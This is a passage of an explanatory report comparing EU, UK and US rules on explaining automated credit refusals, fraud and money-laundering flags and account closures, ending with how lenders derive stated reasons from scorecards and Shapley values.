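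Under the ruling, the bureau's score is not a decision if the bank gives it little weight, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out a week later. German trial courts have mostly favoured customers on this point. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the regional court in Bamberg inferred the score's decisive role from its commercial use and from letters written by banks, and accepted that the score need not be the sole reason for a refusal. TeamBank's argument that SCHUFA's score was only one factor among many failed because the bank used a scorecard made specially for this loan product and consulted it for every application.

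None of this changes much for Joan. Her bank bought a record and calculated the score itself, so the bank made the decision and must explain it.

### The ten-euro phone contract

In the leading case on what the explanation must contain, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The bureau told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The city of Vienna had to enforce that decision but refused, saying the bureau had met its duty, although the bureau had told CK nothing new.

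CK went back to court, and the court appointed an expert to say what the bureau should hand over. The expert's list was long:

- the personal data behind each factor;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that CK received on each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value;
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the rest.

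The information the bureau had given CK showed very good credit standing, but the assessment the phone company used had led to a refusal. The Austrian court saw clear signs that the explanation was untrue, and asked the CJEU whether Article 15 entitled a customer to enough information to check it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation". The customer can require the firm to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data in reaching the result. The court reasoned mainly that she can't properly contest the decision, as Article 22 allows, unless she understands the reasons for it.

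The CJEU ruled that a firm can't simply send a complex formula or describe every step of the process in detail, since neither would be concise and intelligible. The expert's request was wrong on this point. The judgment does not expressly discuss vague summaries, but a summary such as "equal weighting" also fails. The explanation must let the customer understand which of her data the firm used and how, even if the model is complicated.

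The judges also suggested that, for profiling of this kind, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. For example, Joan's bank could write that she would have passed if she had used less than half of her card limits. The judges did not say which changes a firm should choose, so it could mention one that makes the firm look good, or one that the customer can't make.

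EU law requires a faithful explanation through the words "actually applied", much as American law does through "accurately describe". The CJEU told Dun & Bradstreet that if its real assessment of CK differed from the one it had shown her, it must explain how it reached the real one. But the judges did not give CK the means to verify that explanation. She can check her own data for mistakes, while the authority or the court decides on access to other customers' scores, which would let her test whether the stated rule was the real one.

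A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must likewise give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer sees. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a member state can't fix the result in advance. The customer can't be left with nothing, though the firm may well keep its formula secret, since she had no right to receive it anyway.

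### What followed in Austria

In a circular to the financial services trade body on 11 March 2025, the Austrian data protection authority wrote that the standard was now high (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It said that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough and that an answer must deal with the individual's own case. It also reminded firms that they could be fined.

On 28 May, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ordered a credit agency to explain its scoring within four weeks (PPC Land, *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*). The agency had denied making automated decisions and, when pressed, claimed trade secrets without identifying them. The proceedings revealed that it had sent the complainant's scores to companies in 2016 and 2018.

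A stronger decision followed in September. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, published by datenschutz notizen, describes how a consumer applied online for an electricity contract with the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft and was rejected within about a minute, with no human involved. The credit score behind the rejection came from the bureau KSV1870. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) found that KSV1870 had breached Article 22 by calculating and transmitting the score, and Articles 14 and 15 by not explaining it. According to noyb (2025), the privacy group behind the complaint, the authority also barred the bureau from making such checks on the complainant without consent and required both companies to explain their decisions.

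The supreme administrative court then narrowed the right. In a ruling of 11 June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) held that the right to know the logic requires a concrete decision that affected the person. The case concerned a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. Such companies use these scores to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments. The lower court had thought it enough that the score could play a decisive part. The bureau appealed, questioning whether a possible contribution to some unspecified automated decision was sufficient. The judges agreed with the bureau because the lower court had not identified a concrete decision that affected the man.

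This rule could be hard on customers, who must now point to a refusal to get an explanation from the bureau. A shop can refuse a customer by leaving "pay by invoice" off its checkout page, without telling them that it has done so or why. The rule is also difficult to reconcile with the order of May 2025. The scores in that case indicated very good creditworthiness, so it is not obvious that they had led anyone to refuse the man anything.

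In a second ruling on the same day, the court held that general statistics do not become a person's personal data merely because a bureau uses them to calculate his score, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. The consumer had argued that they were his personal data because the bureau had selected them by his age and place of residence. The court left open whether a bureau might have to disclose such statistics as part of its logic. The CJEU may give more guidance, since Kellner and Legath (2025), in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, recorded a further reference to it about automated credit scoring.

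### How much detail German courts want

The SCHUFA case went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which decided it on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after the customer was refused a loan. The 137-page judgment is the most detailed account so far of what a bureau must explain. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA must state which kinds of data it used for this customer, why they help to predict repayment and whether data about her neighbourhood played a part. It must rank the factors by how much they affected the score, starting with the largest, and say how changes in them would have altered the result. It must also explain why 85.96%, which sounds like a good score, meant a high risk. It may keep its formula, coefficients and comparison groups secret.

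A ranked list of factors is close to the principal reasons in an American adverse action notice. The regional court in Bayreuth had asked for more in April 2025. According to the headnote published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), a bureau must explain which inputs affected the score, how, and with what weight. The Wiesbaden and Bayreuth courts therefore disagree about weights, and the Wiesbaden court allowed an appeal.

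According to PwC Legal, SCHUFA's new score, introduced in 2026, uses 12 factors that SCHUFA says it chose with explainability in mind. Consumers can calculate the score themselves from published points.

Complaints have nevertheless continued. vzbv collected cases from consumer advice centres between March and May 2026, but it chose striking ones, so the cases can't show how common the problems are. Some people said SCHUFA had answered specific questions with general information or had not answered at all. Others knew which factor had lowered their score and objected to it. One had lost points for switching providers to save money. Another asked what his flat had to do with his finances. These people were asking for what Górski calls a justification, and the GDPR's right to know the "logic involved" gives them only part of it. The Wiesbaden court's demand that SCHUFA explain why a kind of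 data is predictive comes closest to a justification.

### Fines in Berlin and Hamburg

The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The two best-known German fines over unexplained refusals were far smaller, and both involved credit cards.

In May 2023 the Berlin data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain an automated rejection. A customer with a regular high income and a good SCHUFA score had applied online for a card, and the bank's algorithm had rejected him immediately. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring and would not tell him the reasons for his rejection. He couldn't tell whether the bank had used wrong data, so he could not sensibly contest the decision. The commissioner took into account that the bank had admitted the breach and begun to change its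 procedures.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company in September 2025. As in the Berlin case, the company's systems had rejected several card applicants despite their good credit standing, and the company had not properly answered their requests for reasons. Its cooperation reduced the fine, as had also happened in Berlin. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025) relates the case to Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling.

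Both regulators fined the company for answering customers' direct questions poorly, not for using an algorithm. This is the easiest kind of breach to prove because the regulator only has to read the letter. An explanation that was fluent and specific but false would have been much harder to detect.

### Consumer loans since November 2026

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive removes the dispute over what is "solely" automated, at least for ordinary loans. The rights in Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) apply whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer also takes part. The customer may ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. She may also give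 her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

If the lender refuses a customer, it must tell her without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also tell her this in the notice, along with her right to human assessment and how to contest the decision. The notice does not have to include the reasons, but she can ask for them, as under the GDPR.

Member states had to adopt the rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to the Austrian Parliament's summary of its bill. Germany adopted its law about six months late, in May 2026. A directive does not by itself bind a private bank, so a customer in a country that has not yet adopted the rules can rely only on the GDPR. Her courts should still read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

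The German law also requires a notice similar to the American one under FCRA. According to the text in the Bundesgesetzblatt, a lender that refuses a consumer loan because of a bureau's report must immediately tell the customer what the report contained, which database it consulted and which categories of data it took into account. Unlike the right to human review, this duty also covers mortgages.

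The directive also limits the data a lender can use, and therefore what it has to explain. The lender cannot use data from social networks or sensitive data such as health data, and it cannot rely only on credit history. Joan's scorecard would break the last rule because all four of its characteristics come from her credit record. A European bank would also have to consider her income and expenses.

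### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds another right to an explanation. It applies when a firm bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the firm "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

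In finance, the high-risk systems are those that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, and those that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Car and home insurance are not included, and the Act expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. It is unclear whether a scorecard like the one Joan's bank uses counts as AI. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines place some uses of logistic regression outside the definition, but lenders and their critics can each cite the wording in their favour.

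The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Joan could usually rely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive, so Article 86 adds little for her. It could matter more to someone whose health insurer charges a higher premium after an underwriter has looked at a model's output. The underwriter's involvement takes the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and the directive covers only credit.

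It is uncertain whether a customer can use the Article 86 right yet. The AI Act set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, then moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission's draft applied this delay to the parts of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set out the duties of their makers and users. It did not list Article 86, which is in a later chapter on remedies.

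On a literal reading, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since August 2026. An insurer can reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so Article 86 covers no system before December 2027. Oddly, the literal reading could also entitle a customer to an explanation of a system that nobody has to tell her about, because the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved has also been postponed. The insurer's argument seems at least as strong as the literal reading, and until a court rules, a customer would be unwise to depend on Article 86 alone.

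### A proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in a separate part of the Omnibus, to turn Article 22's prohibition into a permission with conditions. The same three exceptions and the right to human intervention would remain, but a firm could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. This would help lenders, since it is hard to argue that an automated refusal is strictly "necessary" when loan officers have long made such decisions. Another proposed change would let firms reject access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Firms might try to use this against a refused applicant who is preparing a lawsuit.

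These changes were still a proposal in summer 2026, when PPC Land described the negotiations over the GDPR. The delay to the AI Act did not change Article 22 of the GDPR.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Article 22 matched the EU's until 5 February 2026, when the main data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. UK firms no longer need one of three exceptions to make significant decisions by solely automated means. They can now do so on almost any ordinary legal basis, including their own legitimate interests. Tighter limits still apply to the use of sensitive data, and these mainly affect life and health insurers.

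Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, the firm must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling. The safeguards in Article 22C require the firm to give the customer information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

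The 2025 Act does not specify what that information must include and does not mention reasons, although ministers can add detail by regulation. The customer can still use her right of access to ask for meaningful information about the logic. British courts may take account of the CJEU's recent judgments but don't have to follow them. A British bureau can therefore still argue, as SCHUFA did, that it only supplies a number and that the lender decides.

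In its guidance, the ICO recommends more than the statute requires. A good "rationale" explanation would satisfy most of what the CJEU required of Dun & Bradstreet. But the guidance is not binding and is still under review. In June 2025 the ICO promised a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which would carry more weight in court.

Section 157 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 is the British counterpart to the FCRA notice requirement. For most kinds of consumer credit, a lender that refuses an application because of information from a credit reference agency must say so when it tells the customer of the refusal, and must give the agency's name and contact details. It does not have to say what in the agency's information counted against the customer.

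The Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced in July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and communicate in a way that they are likely to understand and that helps them make informed decisions. The FCA's guidance warns firms against algorithms that build in bias, but it doesn't prescribe a list of reasons for a refusal. Arguably, a letter saying only "you did not meet our criteria" breaches the Duty if it predictably leads people to apply repeatedly, damaging their records each time. Customers can't sue under the Duty, but they can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair in each case.

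Under British law, a provider that ends a payment account contract made since 28 April 2026 must generally give 90 days' notice and an explanation specific enough for the customer to understand why. There are exceptions, mainly for suspected crime. No similar general rule covers refused loans, so a British bank may have to explain an account closure more fully than a loan refusal.

### Joan's refusal under the three regimes

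The table covers a case in which Joan's bank bought her record from a credit bureau and then refused her by computer. The bank had also checked her income, as EU law requires, and found no problem with it. The EU column applies to a country that has adopted the Consumer Credit Directive, and the US column covers only federal law.

| What the bank must disclose or offer | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
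| That it used automated processing | Yes, in the refusal | Yes | No |
| Why it refused her | On request: an explanation of the assessment and its logic | On request: meaningful information about the logic | Specific principal reasons, in the notice or on request |
| Where the credit record came from | Yes, with the categories of data used | Yes, the agency's name and contact details | Yes, the agency's name and contact details |
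| Her score of 130 | On request, as personal data | On request, as personal data | Yes, with up to four or five key factors |
| Review by a person | Yes | Yes | No |
| What changes if a loan officer made the final decision | Little | She loses the right to the logic and to a review | She still gets reasons, drawn from what the officer reviewed |

One letter could meet most of the requirements of all three regimes. It would say that a computer model assessed her application, that the main reasons were the debt in collection and her card utilisation, in an order that depends on the method, and that she would have been approved if she had been using less than half of her card limits. It would also name the bureau and explain how to get her record, correct it and ask for a person to review the decision. Of the three regimes, only American law clearly obliges the bank to offer her the specific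 reasons even if she does not know that she can ask for them.

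## What may a bank say when the flag concerns fraud or money laundering?

A bank may generally tell a customer which of her transactions worried it, but not that it has reported her to the authorities. How much more it may say depends on the country, and banks often say less than the law allows. Credit law requires lenders to give reasons partly so that applicants can act on them, but when a bank suspects a crime, the customer may be the criminal and could use the reasons to destroy evidence or get around the next check.

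### How a bank comes to suspect a customer

When someone opens an account, the bank checks her identity, asks what the account is for and rates her risk of money laundering. The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation of 2024 requires banks to consider her occupation, the countries she has links with, the amounts she will deposit and the extent to which they deal with her remotely. A business that handles a lot of cash counts as a sign of higher risk, so a customer can get a high rating without having done anything suspicious. A high rating usually leads to more questions and closer monitoring, and sometimes to refusal.

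Software then monitors the account. Some of it applies fixed rules, and some uses models that compare a payment with the customer's past behaviour or with known frauds. A risk score above the cutoff raises an alert.

Even a good model can flag mostly innocent people, because launderers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's million customers launder money, and its model flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 launderers and 9,990 innocent customers, so about 92% of the people it flags are innocent.

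An analyst therefore reviews the alert and may ask the customer about the payment. *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a US bank to report a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. A transaction can count as suspicious if it is unusual for the customer and the bank, after examining the facts, knows of no reasonable explanation. A convincing answer from the customer removes that ground for suspicion. Without one, the bank must send a suspicious activity report (SAR) to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, within 30 days of first detecting the facts, or 60 days if it can't identify a suspect.

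The EU regulation sets no minimum amount. A bank that suspects a payment involves the proceeds of crime must hold the payment until it has filed a report. It may then carry out the payment if the national financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, gives no contrary instruction within three working days.

In fraud cases, the customer may be the victim. British banks can delay an outgoing payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is deceiving the payer. They must normally tell the payer why, and they must cover any interest or charges caused by the delay, according to TLT's *Legislative changes impacting payment account terms and processes*. The bank has a strong reason to explain the delay, because the payer may be the only person who can describe the fraudster. But a victim's payment can look just like an accomplice's, so the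 bank may not know whether the customer is a victim or an accomplice.

A bank does not have to close a customer's account because it has reported her. Banks may still have felt that they should drop customers they had reported many times, and JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* suggests that some of those customers may have lost access to banking as a result.

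### What the secrecy laws forbid

The US ban covers the report and any information that would reveal its existence, even if disclosure would do no harm. If someone subpoenas a report, the bank must refuse to produce it and must notify FinCEN. FinCEN (2012) warned that employees and outside contractors could face civil and criminal penalties for an unauthorised disclosure. But the ban does not stop a bank from discussing the underlying facts, transactions and documents, as long as nobody involved learns that it has filed a report.

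A bank can't safely reassure innocent customers that it has not reported them, because any customer who didn't get this assurance would know they had been reported.

Under Britain's *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, a person working in a bank or another regulated business commits an offence by revealing that a suspicion report has been made, or that a money-laundering investigation is under way or being considered, if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

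The Court of Appeal considered the part of the tipping-off offence that covers investigations for the first time in *R v Osmond* (2026), according to Burges Salmon's *Court of Appeal clarifies scope of POCA “tipping off” offence*. Osmond, a solicitor, had told a client that the Serious Fraud Office was asking about a London property purchase. He argued that the client already knew about the office's widely publicised investigation into a mining company. The court upheld his conviction because the client had not known that this purchase was under scrutiny. It also held that prosecutors need not prove actual harm to the investigation. A bank therefore can't assume it is safe to give details to a customer who already knows she is under suspicion.

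Burges Salmon notes that the offence requires neither intent nor recklessness. Another section of the act protects people who neither know nor suspect that the disclosure is likely to cause prejudice, but a trained bank employee may struggle to show that they lacked this knowledge or suspicion.

The EU's ban is the broadest. Article 73 of the new regulation prohibits a bank from telling the customer that it has reported her, that it is assessing her transactions for a possible report, or that it is carrying out or may carry out a money-laundering analysis. The ban applies whether or not the disclosure would harm an investigation. The regulation applies to banks from 10 July 2027. Until then, national laws based on an older directive contain a similar ban.

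Telling a customer "We are reviewing your transfer because it may involve money laundering" could therefore be lawful in New York, legally risky in London and unlawful in Paris.

### What banks withhold by choice

American regulators have said that banks were keeping more secret than the law required. In June 2025 three of them asked for ideas on reducing payments fraud, and banks and others replied that they did not know how much they could tell a customer once a report was possible. The answer came in FinCEN's *Joint Statement on SAR Confidentiality* (2026), issued with the main banking regulators. It changed no law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN clarifies that banks may discuss fraud and account closures* (2026) lists what a bank can generally do:

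- tell a customer that it suspects a particular transaction is fraudulent;
- ask where money came from or what a payment is for;
- say that it rejected a deposit because of suspected fraud;
- warn her about a fraud scheme;
- say that a restriction or closure may be related to suspected fraud or other suspicious activity.

The law firm Sidley points out that the statement does not require banks to explain anything, but that they can no longer cite SAR secrecy as a reason to say nothing. Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* advises banks to revise their scripts and closure notices to use the "underlying facts".

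Banks also have a better reason for discretion, which is that an explanation can help money launderers avoid detection. Suppose that a model flags accounts that receive money and send most of it on within an hour. If the bank discloses that time limit, launderers will wait longer before moving the money. Counterfactual explanations are among the most useful things a lender can give a refused borrower, and one who pays down her cards to pass the cutoff has usually become a better risk. In laundering cases they are the most dangerous kind of explanation, because a launderer who slows down his transfers has only become harder to catch.

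This argument justifies hiding thresholds, time windows and how the model combines its inputs. It is a much weaker reason for not mentioning a customer's own transactions, which she already knows about. A bank can say "we were concerned about the three cash deposits you made in May" without revealing its cutoff, although a persistent criminal could still learn something by comparing many such letters.

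### Article 76(5) of the EU regulation

From July 2027, EU customers will have a specific right to an explanation of automated decisions about money laundering. Article 76(5) allows banks to make decisions that result from automated processes, including AI, on three conditions.

The system may use only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence, which covers checks on who customers are and what they do with their accounts. This should include transactions, because monitoring them is part of due diligence. It is less clear whether the system may use warnings from other banks. A separate chapter allows banks to share such information in partnerships, but Article 76(5), read literally, does not permit the system to use it.

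A person must also intervene meaningfully in certain decisions, to make sure they are accurate and appropriate. These are decisions to accept, refuse or drop a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction for someone without an account, and to increase or reduce the checks on a customer. The list does not include holding a single payment from an existing account, so a computer can apparently do that alone.

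Under Article 76(5), the customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, "except in relation to a report". She has these rights even though the article requires an employee to be meaningfully involved in the decision, which would end her rights under Article 22 of the GDPR.

It is unclear how far the exception for reports extends. On a narrow reading, the customer can't ask why the bank reported her but can still ask why it closed her account. On a broad reading, the bank can also refuse to explain a closure that followed from a report. The narrow reading fits the wording better, since a closure and a report are separate decisions. But even on that reading, Article 73 requires the bank to leave out its assessment of her transactions, which may be the main reason for the closure.

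The right will probably work best for people whom a bank refuses or checks more closely when they apply for an account. The bank can tell such a customer that her cash business and her links to a particular country raised her risk rating, as long as it is not also considering a report. After a transaction alert, it may be able to say little. Article 73 does not require the bank to invent a harmless reason instead, and an invented reason would not explain the decision.

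### Fraud tools in the AI Act and Colorado's law

General laws on AI give customers less help. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act does not cover fraud flags, because the Act excludes fraud detection from its high-risk systems. Its high-risk list does not mention banks' money-laundering checks either. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge wrong or discriminatory decisions when they don't know why a firm made them. That argument applies at least as strongly to a frozen account as to a refused loan.

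Colorado's new law excludes these tools too. It also does not require any explanation that would compromise the confidentiality or integrity of a legally required programme for fraud prevention, money-laundering control or sanctions compliance. This second provision matters when a covered decision, such as a loan refusal, also uses a fraud score.

ECOA has no comparable exclusion. A US lender that refuses a loan because a payslip looks forged must still give the applicant its specific reasons. It can write "unable to verify income", a phrase from Regulation B's sample form, if that was the real reason. The applicant then learns what to fix, but not what was wrong with the payslip or whether the lender has reported it.

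### British account closures since April 2026

Britain has gone furthest in requiring providers to explain account closures. Its earlier rules let a payment provider close an account on two months' notice without explanation. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) found this inadequate because customers were unlikely to understand the decision and could struggle to find another provider in time.

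HM Treasury's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) introduced the 90 days' notice and specific reasons that providers must give when they end newer contracts. The notice must also explain how to complain to the provider and mention any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The FCA has updated its guidance to match, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA updates payments and e-money approach document* (2026).

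The exceptions cover many of the cases discussed here. A provider doesn't have to send any notice if it can't complete its due diligence checks, or if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used the account in connection with serious crime, including fraud and money laundering. An earlier draft required a reasonable belief, but the industry objected that this was too hard to meet, and the Treasury lowered the standard to suspicion. Other exceptions cover closures under immigration law or on official orders, and some customers who have probably committed offences while selling goods or services. If the duty to give reasons conflicts with another legal requirement, such as the ban on tipping off, that requirement prevails.

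A customer who lied when opening the account, or who harasses the provider's staff, loses the 90 days, but the provider must still give them reasons without delay.

For some years the rules will not cover most existing customers, because contracts made before 28 April 2026 keep the old terms. After that, withholding a reason will reveal more. Ordinary closures will come with a specific reason, so a customer who is given none can guess that one of a few exceptions applies, and suspected crime is among the most likely.

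### American action on account closures

The US government has focused on why banks close accounts. In August 2025 an executive order on "fair banking" directed regulators to act against closures based on political or religious beliefs or on lawful business activities. Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026) describes what followed, including an inquiry into nine large banks and a rule, in effect since 9 June 2026, that removes reputation risk from bank supervision. The rule also bars two bank regulators, the OCC (which oversees national banks) and the FDIC, from encouraging banks to close accounts because of a customer's views (OCC, 2026).

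The OCC found that nine leading banks had closed accounts over customers' political or religious views, according to CBS News' *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says*. The CFPB has also promised to pursue discriminatory closures, though Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* questions how far its authority extends.

None of this gives the customer a right to know why her bank dropped her. Berry (2026) reported in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* that more than 20,000 consumers abruptly lost accounts in the months before June 2026, and that experts believed banks were responding to the administration's immigration policies. Without a reason, a customer can't tell whether her bank objected to her politics, worried about her immigration status or misread an ordinary payment. Pratt (2026),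 in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, argues that regulators should require banks to explain closures rather than only permit it. If the bank relied on a screening agency's report, the FCRA notice at least tells the customer which agency supplied it.

### An account closed after an alert

Suppose Joan opens an account in late 2027 and says she is a self-employed gardener. Because of her job, the bank's software gives her a slightly raised risk rating and schedules extra checks. Months later she sells her late mother's car and furniture. She deposits $4,000, $3,500 and $3,500 in cash within nine days, then tries to send $10,500 to a builder she has never paid.

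The bank's model raises an alert. Joan's deposits are unusually large for her, and splitting them could be an attempt to avoid the report that US banks must file on cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The bank holds the transfer and an analyst phones Joan. She gives an explanation but has no receipts. The analyst is not satisfied, so the bank files a suspicion report and later closes the account.

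The table compares what the bank may say if this happens in each place, with the same sums in local currency and assuming current law doesn't change.

| Stage | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised rating at opening | May explain it, but need not | May explain it; she can request her data | Must explain the decision to make extra checks, if she asks |
| Transfer held | May say that the transfer looks suspicious and ask about the money | May ask about the money; must normally give reasons if it suspects that someone is deceiving her | May ask about the money, but not say that it is assessing her for a report |
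| Report filed | May not reveal it | May not reveal it if this is likely to prejudice an investigation | May not reveal it |
| Account closed | May cite the deposits and the transfer, or give no reason | Need not send a notice if it reasonably suspects serious crime; otherwise 90 days and specific reasons | Must explain the closure if she asks, but not the report or the assessment behind it |

A US bank could lawfully write: "We are closing your account because we could not establish the source of three cash deposits in May or the purpose of a transfer on 2 June." Joan would then know to get a receipt from the car's buyer. If she asks whether the bank has reported her, it should say that it does not comment on such matters, as it tells every customer who asks.

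The bank is more likely to write that the customer's account "no longer fits our risk appetite", which would not be an acceptable reason under Regulation B for refusing her a loan.

### The two sides

Customers who are wrongly flagged and not told why will find the mistake very hard to correct. The Cato Institute (2026), an American think tank, quotes an account holder who asked why a bank had suspended an account and was told "We can't tell you that". If the problem was a missing receipt or another person's record, the customer could have cleared it up in a few minutes had they known. If the bank closes the account, it may also report the closure to an agency that other banks consult, so the mistake can affect the customer's applications to those banks.

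Investigators fear that a suspect who learns of an inquiry will destroy or alter evidence, or agree on a story with others. In *Osmond* the solicitor discussed with his client how to answer the Serious Fraud Office's questions, and was also convicted of forgery for sending the office a backdated letter. These risks are a strong reason to keep reports and investigations secret, but a weaker reason to close an account without explanation. The closure itself alerts a guilty customer, so withholding the reason mainly affects innocent customers, who are left not knowing why their account was closed.

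Both sides offer thin evidence. They rely on individual stories, consultation responses and legal reasoning, which can't show how often giving a specific reason would help an honest customer clear her name or help a criminal avoid detection. The court in *Osmond* needed to find only that prejudice was likely, so it didn't have to measure it. The Treasury estimated that its rules would cost payment providers £76.1 million over ten years, but didn't quantify the benefit to customers.

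## How is a risk score turned into stated reasons?

A lender finds its reasons by comparing the refused applicant with a reference that scored better. It works out how much each input contributed to the difference in score and puts the largest contributions into words. With a scorecard, calculating the contributions takes only subtraction. With a complex model, the lender also needs a rule for dividing joint effects among the inputs that produce them. Changing the reference, the rule, the way inputs are grouped or the wording can change which reasons the customer reads.

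### Points lost on a scorecard

The two example methods in the CFPB's commentary differ only in whether the reference is the average of applicants who narrowly passed or of all applicants. The lender can calculate these averages while developing the scorecard or later, from the applications it receives.

Joan scored 130 and needed 160. Suppose that applicants who only just passed averaged 165 points and that all applicants averaged 218, divided like this:

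| Characteristic | Joan | Average of those who just passed | Joan's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Joan's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts in collection | 40 | 70 | 30 | 76 | 36 |
| Card utilisation | 20 | 40 | 20 | 62 | 42 |
| Age of oldest account | 35 | 28 | −7 | 42 | 7 |
| Inquiries in past six months | 35 | 27 | −8 | 38 | 3 |
| Total | 130 | 165 | 35 | 218 | 88 |

When Joan is compared with the applicants who just passed, her main problem is her debt, followed by her card utilisation. There is no third reason, because she did better than that group on the other two characteristics. When she is compared with all applicants, utilisation comes first. In this second comparison, a bank that always lists four reasons would also include the age of her accounts and her inquiries, although together they explain only 10 of the 88 points.

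Utilisation also came first in the earlier comparison with the best possible score, by 55 points to 50. The commentary doesn't mention this comparison, but *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) calls it common practice to set the reference at or near the best values. But this favours characteristics that can earn a lot of points, even if few approved customers earn them.

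The shortfalls add up exactly to the difference in total score, whichever reference the bank picks, because the points for one characteristic never depend on another.

### Dividing an effect that two inputs share

In a boosted tree model or a neural network, the effects of different inputs often depend on each other. In the earlier example, a debt in collection and high utilisation each added 2 units of risk alone, but together they added 10. A lender could reset one input at a time to see how far the risk falls, a method known as "drop one". Resetting the debt lowers the risk by 8 units, and so does resetting utilisation. These reductions add up to 16 units, although the two inputs together added only 10. Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025), a paper from a company that builds credit models for lenders, describes drop one as common for logistic regression but inaccurate for machine-learning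 models, because it can't account for such interactions.

The usual remedy is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input k is:

φ(k) = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that doesn't contain k, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score once those inputs have been added. The second bracket is the change in the score when k is added next. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which the inputs in S, and no others, are added before k. The formula therefore gives k's average effect over every order.

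Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Two inputs that have the same effect in every combination must get equal shares, and an input that never changes the score must get a share of zero. If the score is a sum of parts, each input's share must be the sum of its shares of those parts, so software can calculate the shares for each tree in a boosted model separately and add them up.

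These conditions leave open what value to use for an input that is treated as "absent". A credit model needs a value in every field, so it can't produce a score from three inputs while the other seven are empty. Somebody has to fill in those seven, and the methods lenders use differ mainly in how the values are chosen.

### Baseline Shapley at Wells Fargo

Nair and his co-authors, who worked on model risk at the American bank Wells Fargo, fill the empty fields from the reference. In their method, called baseline Shapley, v(S) is the model's score for a record that has the applicant's values for the inputs in S and the reference's values for the others. With three inputs there are eight such records, and the lender runs the model on each.

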